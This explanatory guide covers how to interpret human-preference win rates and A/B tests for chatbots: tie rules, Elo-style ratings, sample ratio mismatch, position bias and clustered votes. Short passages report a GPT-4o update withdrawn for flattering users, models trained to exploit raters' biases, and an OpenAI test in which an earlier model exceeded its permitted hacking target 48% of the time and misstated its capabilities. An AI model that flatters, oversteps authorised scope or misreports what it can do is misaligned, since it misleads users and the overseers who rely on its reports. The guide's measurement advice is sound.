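# When to trust a human-preference win rate: lessons from online experiments

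## Preference win rates and online experiments: the basics

AI developers typically report that a new model improves on an old one by giving a win rate, such as "Users preferred the new model 55% of the time." To measure it, someone shows people two answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and counts how often they pick the new model's answer. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a new version of the company's chatbot, reported a win rate of 64.78% against the previous version, from two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that in early testing, users of its coding tool preferred its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time.

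A win rate above 50% is some evidence that people like the new model more. Readers need to know much more before taking it as evidence that the model is better aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as it should towards the people who use it. They need to know how many people voted, on which prompts, how ties were counted, and whether another sample of users would give 55% again or 49%. People may have liked the new answers because they were more accurate, or because they were longer and more complimentary. The model may also have got worse in ways the voters could not see, and the preference may fade within a month. xAI's announcement omits even the number of comparisons, the rule for ties and the margin of error.

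Companies that run large websites have faced most of these questions for two decades, because they test changes on their users and have often misread the results. Their methods need some adapting because a conversation is a different product from a search page, but the basic vocabulary still applies.

### How preferences enter training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Post-training follows and shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and developers score each answer using a set of reward signals. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely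 and low-scoring ones less likely.

People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers commonly collect a sample of human ratings and train a second model, a reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores each answer to a prompt, and developers train the main model to get high scores. Some reward models learn from no direct human votes. For Grok 4.1, xAI used other AI models to judge qualities that have no checkable right answer, such as style and personality.

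Developers often judge the finished model with the same kind of signal they used to train it. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a candidate on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI also used thumbs data as one of the reward signals in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. If raters favor confident answers even when they are no better, the reward model learns that bias and the main model learns to exploit it. Similar raters then prefer the new model's answers in the final comparison, and the result looks like a gain. The win rate may be an accurate count of votes, but it gives less independent support than it would if the developers had never trained on votes.

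### The win rate

Let W, L and T be the numbers of comparisons that the new model wins, loses and ties. The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

A reported win rate should come with its rule for ties, because the rule changes the result. With 450 wins, 350 losses and 200 ties, the win rate is (450 + 100) / 1,000, or 55%, when each tie counts as half a win. Dropping the ties gives 450/800, or 56%, and counting only outright wins gives 450/1,000, or 45%.

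A tie is commonly counted as half a win. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses human preference labels of 0, 0.5 and 1. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a comparison of how well AI systems do remote work, records a majority verdict of "indifferent" as 50/50. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, counts a tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two matches with the same outcome, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). For a single pair of models, this gives the same win rate as counting a tie as half a win.

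The formula hides how the votes split between wins, losses and ties. A model with 100 wins, no losses and 900 ties has a win rate of 55%, and so does a model with 550 wins, 450 losses and no ties. In the first case, people can rarely tell the two models apart, and they prefer the new one whenever they can. In the second, they notice a difference every time, and 45% of the votes go against the new model. Reading those 450 losses could help show what the new model does badly, but if a developer publishes only the 55%, readers can't tell whether there were any losses.

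### From a win rate to a rating

Leaderboards compare many models at once, and for that they turn votes into ratings. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Chatbot Arena* (2024) adopted for language models. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that the probability that i beats j is

p = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The odds of winning, p/(1−p), then equal e^(θᵢ−θⱼ), so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Rating scales in the style of Elo, the system that chess players use, express the same difference in points, with 400 points for every factor of ten in the odds:

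rating gap = 400·log10(p/(1−p))

For a 55% win rate, the odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. The base-10 logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.087, and multiplying that by 400 gives about 35 points.

| Win rate | Odds | Rating gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 |
| 64.78% | 1.84 | 106 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 147 |
| 90.9% | 10.0 | 400 |

Converting points to win rates is useful because points can make a small preference sound large. xAI described Grok 4.1's lead of 31 points over the best model from any other company on LMArena as "a commanding margin". By the formula, a 31-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54.5%, so Grok 4.1 would still lose about 45% of its comparisons with that model.

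Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because whoever builds the scale chooses its zero point. *Remote Labor Index*, for example, sets its human baseline at 1,000. With two models, the rating gap is the win rate in different units. With many models, the Bradley–Terry assumption starts to matter, because it gives each model a single score regardless of its opponent. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, the assumption implies that A beats C about 60% of the time. Actual votes may not fit this pattern, since A might beat B on tone and lose to C on code.

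The rating formula also shows how close the training signal can be to the measure of success. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of post-training at Anthropic, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at each turn. It converts the workers' win rates into rating points, and it converts differences in reward-model scores at about 174 points per unit. That constant is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, which follows from the rating formula if reward-model scores are Bradley–Terry scores. The paper calls win fractions, ratings and reward-model scores conceptually interchangeable, but it keeps separate scales to avoid confusing crowdworkers' preferences with the reward model's predictions.

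A reward-model win rate is the share of comparisons in which a reward model, rather than a person, prefers the new model's answer. If the new model was trained against that same reward model, a high win rate mostly confirms that the training worked as designed. Finding out whether people also prefer the new model's answers requires votes from people.

### A/B tests

In a side-by-side comparison, one person sees two answers and judges them. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version of a product (control) or a new one (treatment) and compares outcomes. Users don't have to compare the versions or even know that there are two.

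*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the standard textbook by people who led experimentation at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, opens with a test of ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding text from the line below. The idea had low priority and sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer noticed how easy it was to code, built it, and began showing the new headlines to some users at random and the old ones to others. A few hours later, an alert went off because revenue from the new version was unusually high. Such alerts usually point to a bug, such as software that logs revenue twice, and experimenters call the general suspicion of striking figures Twyman's law. But this gain was real, and it held up when Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period.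 The new headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the key measures of user experience.

In any A/B test, software assigns each user to a version, typically by a calculation on the user's identifier, so that the same person gets the same version on every visit. The software also logs what users do. At the end, analysts average each measure within each group, and the difference between the two averages is the estimated effect of the change.

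Random assignment lets experimenters conclude that the change caused the difference. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy use explains both, since heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. A developer who compared people who opted in to a new chatbot with those who didn't would have the same problem, because the keenest users tend to opt in first.

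Experimenters choose in advance the primary metric they will use to judge success, which they call the overall evaluation criterion. It has to move within the weeks that a test lasts and still predict the long-term results the company wants. Revenue alone would have been a bad primary metric for Bing, because the easiest way to raise it is to cover the page with ads. The number of searches would have been no better, because a worse search engine makes people search again, as Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) point out in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. Similarly, people might send a chatbot more messages because its answers got worse.

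A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen, even if the primary metric improves. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a Bing test of extra links inside ads, which aimed to raise revenue per user without reducing engagement. The links raised revenue, but pages loaded more slowly and the user metrics got worse. Showing slightly fewer ads offset the space the links took, and the feature then earned tens of millions of dollars a year without leaving users worse off. For a chatbot, the primary metric might be a win rate and a guardrail might be the rate of factual errors.

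### Reading the result of a test

Suppose that 50,000 users get the current chatbot (the control group) and 50,000 get a new one (the treatment group). The primary metric is the share of users who give at least one thumbs-up. If that share is 5.0% in the control group and 5.3% in the treatment group, the estimated effect is 0.3 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary if the company repeated the experiment with other users. For two groups of n users each, it is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the metric across users. Here it is 0.14 points.

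A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.03 to 0.57 points. Over many experiments, intervals built this way would contain the true effect 95% of the time. The new chatbot's true advantage may therefore be almost zero or nearly double the observed one.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the change has no effect and that the rest of the statistical model is right. It is about 0.03 in the example, and experimenters conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects examples of software vendors and writers of A/B testing books mistaking the p-value for the probability that a result is due to chance. This interpretation is wrong because the calculation already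 assumes that chance alone produced the result.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 50,000 users in each group, the power to detect a true effect of 0.3 points is a little under 60%, short of the usual target of 80%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give a rule of thumb for reaching that target, n = 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For δ = 0.3 points, n is about 84,000. Halving δ quadruples n, which is why confirming a small improvement in a chatbot takes so many users.

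### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose that the test was fair and large, and that the 55% is real. A reader could still take it to show any of these:

- People chose the new model. On the prompts in the test, they picked its answers more often. A win rate measures this directly.
- People are better served by the new model. Its answers do more for what users would want if they knew the facts and had time to think: the code works, the medical advice is right.
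- The new model follows its behavioural standard more closely. Developers write documents that set out how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and the new model departs from its document less often.

In its account of training, OpenAI says it rewards answers that users like, and lists this separately from whether the answers are correct and helpful, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether they are safe.

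How well a vote tracks the user's interests depends a lot on the task. Users told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.6 was better at reading the context before changing their code. Programmers find out fairly soon whether code runs, so their preference is decent evidence that the model serves them better. In conversation, it is harder to judge from a vote which model serves the user better. xAI published replies from an older and a newer version of Grok to a user who writes that they miss their cat. The older version's reply offers sympathy and asks for a favourite memory. The newer version's reply is longer, dwells on "the quiet spots where they used to sleep" and ends with a heart. Many people would vote for the newer reply, some because it would comfort them and others because it is better written, but a vote doesn't record the reason or how the user felt a week later.

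Checking whether a model keeps to its standard usually requires separate tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, calls Astra the company's most aligned model and supports this with tests of conduct. In one test, the model gets a difficult or impossible hacking task, and testers check whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. On a benchmark of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. OpenAI designed these tests, and each covers a narrow kind of conduct, so they do not establish good behaviour in general. But they bear directly on alignment, and a voter comparing two finished answers would rarely see the behaviour they measure.

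An alignment improvement is a change that makes a model act more as its stated behavioural standard and its users' considered interests require. Both parts are necessary. A developer could write a standard that mainly keeps people subscribed, and a model that followed it more closely would be no better for users. A user may also have an interest in deceiving someone else, which a decent standard forbids. The definition doesn't include popularity, so a model can become better aligned and lose votes. For example, a model that admits it found no references will sometimes lose to an older model that invents three.

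## Establishing what was counted and whether the comparison was fair

A developer that reports a preference for its new model may have asked paid raters, visitors to a public website or its own customers. It may also have used a reward model instead of people to choose between responses. These judges see different prompts, so the resulting win rates measure different things. Readers need to know who or what judged the responses, on which prompts and against which older model, before they can check the arithmetic and decide whether the comparison was fair to both models.

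### Paid raters

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, publishes the HUMAINE leaderboard, for which people chat with two unnamed models and judge them. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) gives results for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, a day after their launch. More than 2,000 people in Britain and the United States took part in nearly 2,900 conversations. Prolific picks participants to represent the population, so its results describe a broader public than regular visitors to an AI website.

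Participants mostly talk about everyday matters. When Prolific classified 116,000 conversations in June 2026, about half were requests for information and fewer than 3% were for technical help. Sol, which OpenAI built for difficult reasoning and long tasks, ranked 38th of 54 models, behind the cheaper Terra at 27th. These ranks are decent evidence of which of the two people prefer to chat with, but almost no evidence of which writes better code.

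The baseline also matters a lot. Bhatia estimates that Terra beats Sol in 61% of comparisons but beats GPT-5.2 Chat, an older OpenAI model, in only 43%. A launch post could accurately report either number, so readers can't tell much from a win rate without knowing which model was the opponent.

### Public voting sites

Visitors to Arena (formerly LMArena) write their own prompts and vote on the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can take part and vote as often as they like. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard and lets developers test several variants privately before a release. Arena publishes each score with a confidence interval and the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

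An Arena score shows which models visitors prefer on the prompts they choose to type there. The mix of prompts changes over time. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new comparisons include longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the older votes from this experiment, although the models had not changed.

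### Reward-model win rates

Human votes take time to collect. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, on 30 July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals, a ranking in which a reward model votes instead. Arena takes real prompts and answers from its live comparisons and asks the model being ranked to answer each prompt. The reward model then scores the existing answer and the new one. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a fractional vote, so a lead of one point counts as 73% of a win. Arena combines these votes with the human votes for other models to compute the model's ranking score.

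The result is a prediction of what earlier voters would have chosen. Arena tested the method with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026. Such a reward model could predict badly if a later model writes in a style voters had rarely seen by then, or if voters' tastes have changed since.

The prediction is even weaker evidence when developers have trained the model to score well on it. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe SearchLLM, a model that writes answers to searches on the Chinese social platform RedNote. They trained it using scores from a set of rules and AI judges, then evaluated it with the same set. Its average score for avoiding false or unsupported statements rose from 0.918 to 0.984. Experts who compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model wrote them also preferred SearchLLM.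 Their votes are better evidence, although experts had also helped to calibrate the AI judges.

When a model acts as the judge, a win rate may measure something other than preference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of that model, includes a test of a simulator that imitates the software tools a coding agent uses. OpenAI showed an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a real record of an agent's work and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the real record 52.5% of the time. A result near 50% is good here because it means the judge could hardly tell the two apart.

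### Reactions

Many chatbots let users press thumbs up or thumbs down, and Meta has used "love" reactions in the same way. The judges are the users who react, and the prompts come from ordinary use. The baseline is normally the version other users have at the same time. A rise in thumbs up shows that people pressed the button more often, but not what users who didn't react thought.

A developer could use "the rate of positive feedback" to mean either the share of answers that get a thumbs up or the share of reactions that are positive, and the two can move in opposite directions. If 1,000 answers from the old model get 30 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and 1,000 from the new model get 40 and 20, the share of answers with a thumbs up rises by a third, from 3% to 4%, but the positive share of reactions falls from 75% to 67%.

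Companies also infer reactions from what users do next. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which of several models should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the router is trained on signals that include when users switch models, preference rates and measured correctness. Agent Arena, a leaderboard Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks, uses signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and retries. These signals cover people who would never press a button, but they are harder to interpret. A user might retry because the first result was useless, or because it was good enough to be worth a variation.

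### Engagement and retention

Wu and colleagues also ran an A/B test of SearchLLM on RedNote in 2026, comparing it with the version then in production, which had not gone through their reinforcement learning. Each version received 10% of the traffic. The share of sessions in which users spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which users immediately rephrased their search fell by 2.81%.

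An A/B test like this one shows whether a change altered what people did, but it takes further argument to show that the change helped them. Longer answers take longer to read, so time on the page can rise without a gain in quality. The fall in repeated searches makes it more likely that the answers improved, though people also stop searching when they give up. Retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month, is harder to raise by padding answers, but it takes longer to measure and can reflect habit as well as satisfaction.

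Both of RedNote's figures are relative changes. If users had spent five seconds on the answer in 50% of sessions, a relative rise of 1.03% would bring that to about 50.5%. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many sessions the change affected.

### What published reports leave out

| Report | Who judged | Sample | Uncertainty | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4.1 against the previous version | Users in live traffic | Not given | Not given | Rule not given |
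| Bhatia, Terra against Sol | Recruited people in Britain and the US | 199 direct conversations | In words only | Dropped for results on single qualities |
| Arena, public leaderboard | Any visitor | At least 1,000 votes per model | Interval for each score | One win and one loss |
| OpenAI, simulator test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Not given | Not given | Rule not given |
| Wu and colleagues, A/B test | RedNote users | 10% of traffic per version; no user count or duration | About ±0.1 points for reading time | Does not apply |

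xAI's omissions are the most serious of these, because a reader cannot tell whether 64.78% came from 500 votes or 500,000. Bhatia gives no numerical intervals but does warn that about 1,100 comparisons per model can place it in a tier and cannot fix its exact rank. In RedNote's case, the number of users is probably not the problem, since the platform has over 150 million page views a day. The missing duration matters more, because a gain over three days and a gain over three months are different findings.

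### How ties change the win rate

The choice of tie rule matters most when ties are common. If a new model wins 30% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties 50%, its win rate is 55% with ties as half a win and 60% with ties dropped. If t is the share of ties, the two are related by

win rate with ties as half = 50% + (1 − t) × (win rate with ties dropped − 50%)

Dropping ties therefore moves the win rate further from 50%.

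In the 199 conversations comparing Terra with Sol, Terra won 74% of the votes on task performance, excluding ties. About four in ten task-performance votes across the whole HUMAINE leaderboard are ties. If that held for this pair, counting each tie as half a win would lower Terra's 74% to about 64%. Bhatia gives 61% for the same pair, but that figure measures overall preference and comes from a statistical model fitted to the whole leaderboard's comparisons. xAI doesn't say how it handled ties. If it dropped them, and they made up 40% of its comparisons, counting them as half a win each would lower Grok 4.1's 64.78% to about 59%.

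In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of the votes in each of three collections of Arena votes were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. When the ratings ignored ties, the predictions improved slightly, by 0.5% to 3% on average depending on the rating system, even though the results to predict still included ties.

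To find out what ties indicate, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings was a poor predictor of whether they would tie. This evidence is only suggestive, because an AI model rated the prompts and the gain in prediction is small. But it fits Prolific's experience that raters often choose a tie when both models handle an everyday question competently.

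The tie rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If ties count as half a win, adding easy prompts to a test moves the win rate closer to 50% because they produce more ties, even if the new model is far better on hard prompts. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately, ideally for easy and hard prompts, lets readers see this effect and count ties however they prefer.

### Choosing the denominator

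Any rate depends on its denominator. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports that the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. An older model makes four claims per answer, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, so about 34% of its answers contain at least one error if errors are independent. A newer model makes five claims per answer, each with an 8% chance of being wrong, and about 34% of its answers also contain at least one error. Readers should use the rate per claim to judge how far to trust a single claim, but the rate per answer if they will act on the whole answer. OpenAI's choice of conversations may also have favored the new model, since users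 had picked out questions on which its predecessors failed.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) collects misread experiments from Microsoft. In one, a team moved a block of links higher up the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site. The block's click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times users saw the block, fell by 40%. Clicks had risen by 74%, and the rate fell only because the number of times users saw the block had risen by 200%. Revenue also went up, and the change turned out to be a good one.

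Another MSN test made links open in a new browser tab, and the home page's average loading time seemed to get 8% worse. Users no longer had to return to the page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly, so the average no longer included those fast reloads. The same could happen with a chatbot. If a new model answers a question fully the first time, users send fewer easy follow-ups, and the average rating per answer may fall because a larger share of the questions are hard.

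Arena fixed a fault of this kind in September 2026. Agent Arena's steerability score had measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. This gave models that made many mistakes many chances to score and gave no credit for getting the work right the first time. Arena now evaluates every turn that it can judge.

Averages over active users are especially misleading, because a change to the product can affect who stays active. Suppose a chatbot has 60 heavy users who send 15 messages each and 40 light users who send 2.5 each, for a total of 1,000 messages, or 10 per user. A new version then drives away all the light users but doesn't change how much the heavy users send. Messages per active user rise from 10 to 15, an apparent gain of 50%, while total messages fall by 10%. Dividing the remaining 900 messages by all 100 people assigned the new version gives 9 per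 user, which matches the 10% fall in total messages.

Splitting users into groups can mislead for the same reason. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test in which analysts looked separately at users who saw a certain kind of extra link and users who didn't. Visits per user rose in both groups but didn't change significantly across all users. The new version showed the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than the users who still did, but more active than the rest of the group without links, so their move raised both averages. An analyst who compares only the conversations in which a model didn't refuse, or only those that lasted ten messages, is likely to make this mistake, because the model affects which conversations qualify.

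### Checking for missing users

Experimenters can catch many of these problems by counting the users in each group before looking at any outcome. If a test was meant to split users evenly but the counts are uneven, which experimenters call a sample ratio mismatch, some users have probably gone missing for a reason connected with the change.

Suppose a test assigns 50,000 users to each of two chatbots, and the new chatbot has no effect. In each group, 2,500 users give a thumbs-up, which is 5.0%. But a logging fault loses the records of 2,800 users of the new chatbot who never reacted. Its thumbs-up rate becomes 2,500/47,200, or 5.3%, which looks like a gain but is due entirely to the fault.

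A chi-squared test shows whether chance could explain the uneven split. It compares the observed number of users in each group with the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The data contain 97,200 users, so an even split would put 48,600 in each group. Each group is off by 1,400, which gives

χ² = 1,400²/48,600 + 1,400²/48,600 ≈ 80.7

For two groups, that corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, so chance is not a credible explanation. The thumbs-up result is not safe to interpret until someone has found the missing users.

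A split of 51.4% to 48.6% would not have raised much suspicion by itself. Among only 1,000 users, it would have a p-value of about 0.38, which is consistent with chance. A very uneven split can be alarming even in a small test. SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a browser extension that runs this test, gives the example of 600 and 400 users where the experimenter expected 500 each, which has a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

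The extension raised an alarm at p-values below 0.01. Microsoft's experimentation team uses a stricter threshold of 0.0005 to avoid false alarms, and says that real mismatches usually produce far smaller values. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, every test must pass this check before the team reveals the test's results. About 6% of Microsoft's tests have had a mismatch. At LinkedIn, the figure was once about 10% for tests that analyse only users who met some condition, such as visiting a certain page.

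The missing users are often the ones the change affected most. An MSN team increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16 and expected engagement to rise, but measured engagement fell. The test had also failed the check, with too few users in the new version. Bot-detection software had removed some people from the data because they clicked through so many cards. Once the team restored them, the results showed that engagement had risen. A chatbot company that filters out suspiciously heavy users could easily remove the people who like a new model best.

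Wu and colleagues describe how they assigned RedNote's users but report no check of this kind. Their result may well be sound, but readers can't rule out a mismatch.

### A/A tests and logging errors

An A/A test assigns users to two groups at random and gives both the same version of the product. There is no true difference, so about 5% of the comparisons should have a p-value below 0.05. If a company runs 100 such comparisons and 15 are significant, something is wrong with the way it assigns users, logs their behaviour or calculates its standard errors.

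An A/A test before the real experiment can also reveal carryover effects, in which an earlier experiment still affects how users behave. If last month's test gave half the users a chatbot that annoyed them, and the company reuses the same groups this month, that half may look worse whichever chatbot it gets. Kohavi and colleagues list carryover and click tracking among the causes of puzzling results that took them weeks or months to explain.

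An A/A test will miss logging errors that appear only when the versions differ. Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones and found changes in how often calls connected, which the notifications shouldn't have affected. The app stores records of what users do and sends them when the phone is on wifi. The new notifications kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, so more of the records reached Skype, and the calls themselves may not have changed at all. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend also counting the same events on the company's own servers, which lose almost no data, and comparing the two totals. A chatbot developer should do this for thumbs-up data from phones, particularly if the new model's speed changes how long the app stays open.

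### Giving both models the same conditions

In a side-by-side comparison, each rater sees both models, so the models can't end up with different groups of users, but they can still face different conditions. The equivalent of an A/A test is to show raters two answers from the same model. If the organiser labels one of them "new" at random, that answer should win about 50% of the time.

Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, since they may otherwise vote for a brand or for whatever is new. Arena counts only the votes that visitors cast while the models are anonymous, and reveals the names afterwards. An answer can still reveal the model by naming its maker, so organisers need to look for such answers and discard the votes on them.

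The order of the answers should be random. Raters may favour the first answer or the one on the left, which is called position bias. If two models are equally good and raters pick the left-hand answer 55% of the time, a model that always appears on the left will have a win rate of 55%. Random order removes this advantage, but votes based on position still pull the win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of raters always pick the left-hand answer and the rest prefer the new model 60% of the time, its win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%.

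Arena found a bias towards the left-hand model in the votes that it began counting in May 2026, and corrected for it in the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write such a correction is

log-odds that the left-hand model wins = θ_left − θ_right + γ

where γ is the advantage of being on the left, which the software estimates from the votes together with the scores. Arena also found that a model had an advantage if its maker had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, and it added a second term for that. It did not publish the size of either bias with the announcement.

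This second bias matters for any developer who tests a new model by having it continue old conversations. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol rewrite the last answer (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The comparison is fair in that both models face the same prompts, but the users were responding to GPT-5.5 and might have asked Sol for something else. The conversations also came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and OpenAI left out any that contained anything other than text.

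Differences in speed can also make the comparison unfair. If one answer appears ten seconds before the other, raters may read it first or reward the model for being faster. Organisers can prevent this by waiting until both answers are ready before showing either. The win rate then leaves out speed, which real users care about, so developers should report it separately.

Both models should also have the same system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Otherwise raters may prefer the new model because of an instruction such as "be warm and concise", which the old model could also have followed. A developer may have good reason to launch a new prompt and a new model together, but the win rate then measures their combined effect.

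The company that runs a model can also affect the result. In August 2026 Arena changed its scores for two versions of the image generator Cosmos3 so that they reflected the models' native service rather than an outside host's. The baseline model can change too. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it published earlier. "GPT-5.5" in a comparison from July 2026 may therefore not be the model people first used in April. Reports should give the date and version of both models.

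### Counting missing votes and failed answers

Even a blind, randomized comparison can be unfair if it discards failed responses and one model fails more often than the other. For example, a new model might take too long or return an empty answer on 100 of 1,000 prompts, while the old model always answers. If the website discards those failures and the new model wins 495 of the remaining 900 comparisons and loses 405, its win rate is 55%. Counting the failures as losses lowers that to 495/1,000, or 49.5%, which no longer shows a preference for the new model.

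Organisers can check for this by recording, for each model, how many prompts it received, how many of its answers appeared on screen and how many of its comparisons ended in a vote. Comparisons can also be lost because of raters' choices. When Arena creates comparisons from ordinary chats, it leaves out those where the visitor skips the vote. This does little harm to a comparison of two models if people skip mostly when both answers are bad, but it inflates a model's win rate if they skip when that model gives a confusing answer.

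Refusals are harder to classify. If the new model refuses to help someone write a threatening letter, that person may skip the vote or choose the older model, which wrote the letter. A vote for the older model correctly records the person's preference, even though the new model was right to refuse. If the new model refuses to explain how to dispose of old medicines, a loss reflects a real fault. Developers can distinguish these cases by counting refusals separately and having someone other than the voter judge whether each one was right.

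## Calculating how uncertain the win rate is

Even a fair comparison gives a slightly different win rate each time someone repeats it with new votes. If the votes are independent, so that one vote is no guide to the error in another, the standard error of a win rate p from n votes is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a win rate of 55% from 1,000 votes, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 51.9% to 58.1%. With 100 votes, the interval is 45% to 65%. This includes values below 50%, so people may prefer the old model.

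Counting each tie as half a win makes the standard error slightly smaller, because a score of 0.5 is closer to the average than a score of 1 or 0. If t is the share of ties, p(1 − p) becomes p(1 − p) − t/4. With 450 wins, 350 losses and 200 ties, the standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 1.4.

The same reasoning gives the number of votes a test needs. To detect a true win rate of 52%, as against 50%, with 80% power,

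n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.25 is p(1 − p) at 50%. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800 votes, and detecting 51% takes nearly 20,000. A much smaller test will usually miss a real preference, and its significant results are more likely to be false positives, as Kohavi and colleagues warn.

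### Votes that share a prompt or a person

These numbers are too optimistic for most preference tests because the votes are not independent. If the new model makes an obvious mistake on one prompt and ten people vote on that answer, most will vote against it. A rater who dislikes long answers will repeatedly vote against the wordier model.

A/B tests have the same problem when the company randomises one unit, such as users, but analyses another, such as messages. One talkative user can then contribute hundreds of related observations. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) explains that analysis is simple when the two units match, for example when a company assigns users at random and compares averages per user. GitHub's tests of a code-editing model avoid the problem for most metrics by computing one figure per user, according to *Building a Unified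 Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026).

Some tests randomise conversations instead. In the coding-agent tests in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), the same user could rate several conversations with different versions. Someone who gives everything five stars then raises both versions' averages, and the effect mostly cancels out when the versions are compared. But someone who strongly prefers one version still gives several related ratings, so the analyst needs to know which user gave each rating.

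Statisticians call each group of related votes a cluster. If every cluster has the same number of votes, the variance of the win rate grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per cluster, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, votes on the same prompt are no more alike than votes on different prompts. If ρ is 1, everyone agrees about each prompt, and ten votes on it give no more information than one.

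Suppose a developer collects 2,000 votes on 200 prompts, ten on each, and the new model wins 54%. The naive standard error is 1.11 points, which puts the result 3.6 standard errors above 50%. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Multiplying the naive standard error by the square root of 2.8 raises it to 1.86 points.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes | z | 95% interval |
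|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 3.6 | 51.8% to 56.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,053 | 2.6 | 51.0% to 57.0% |
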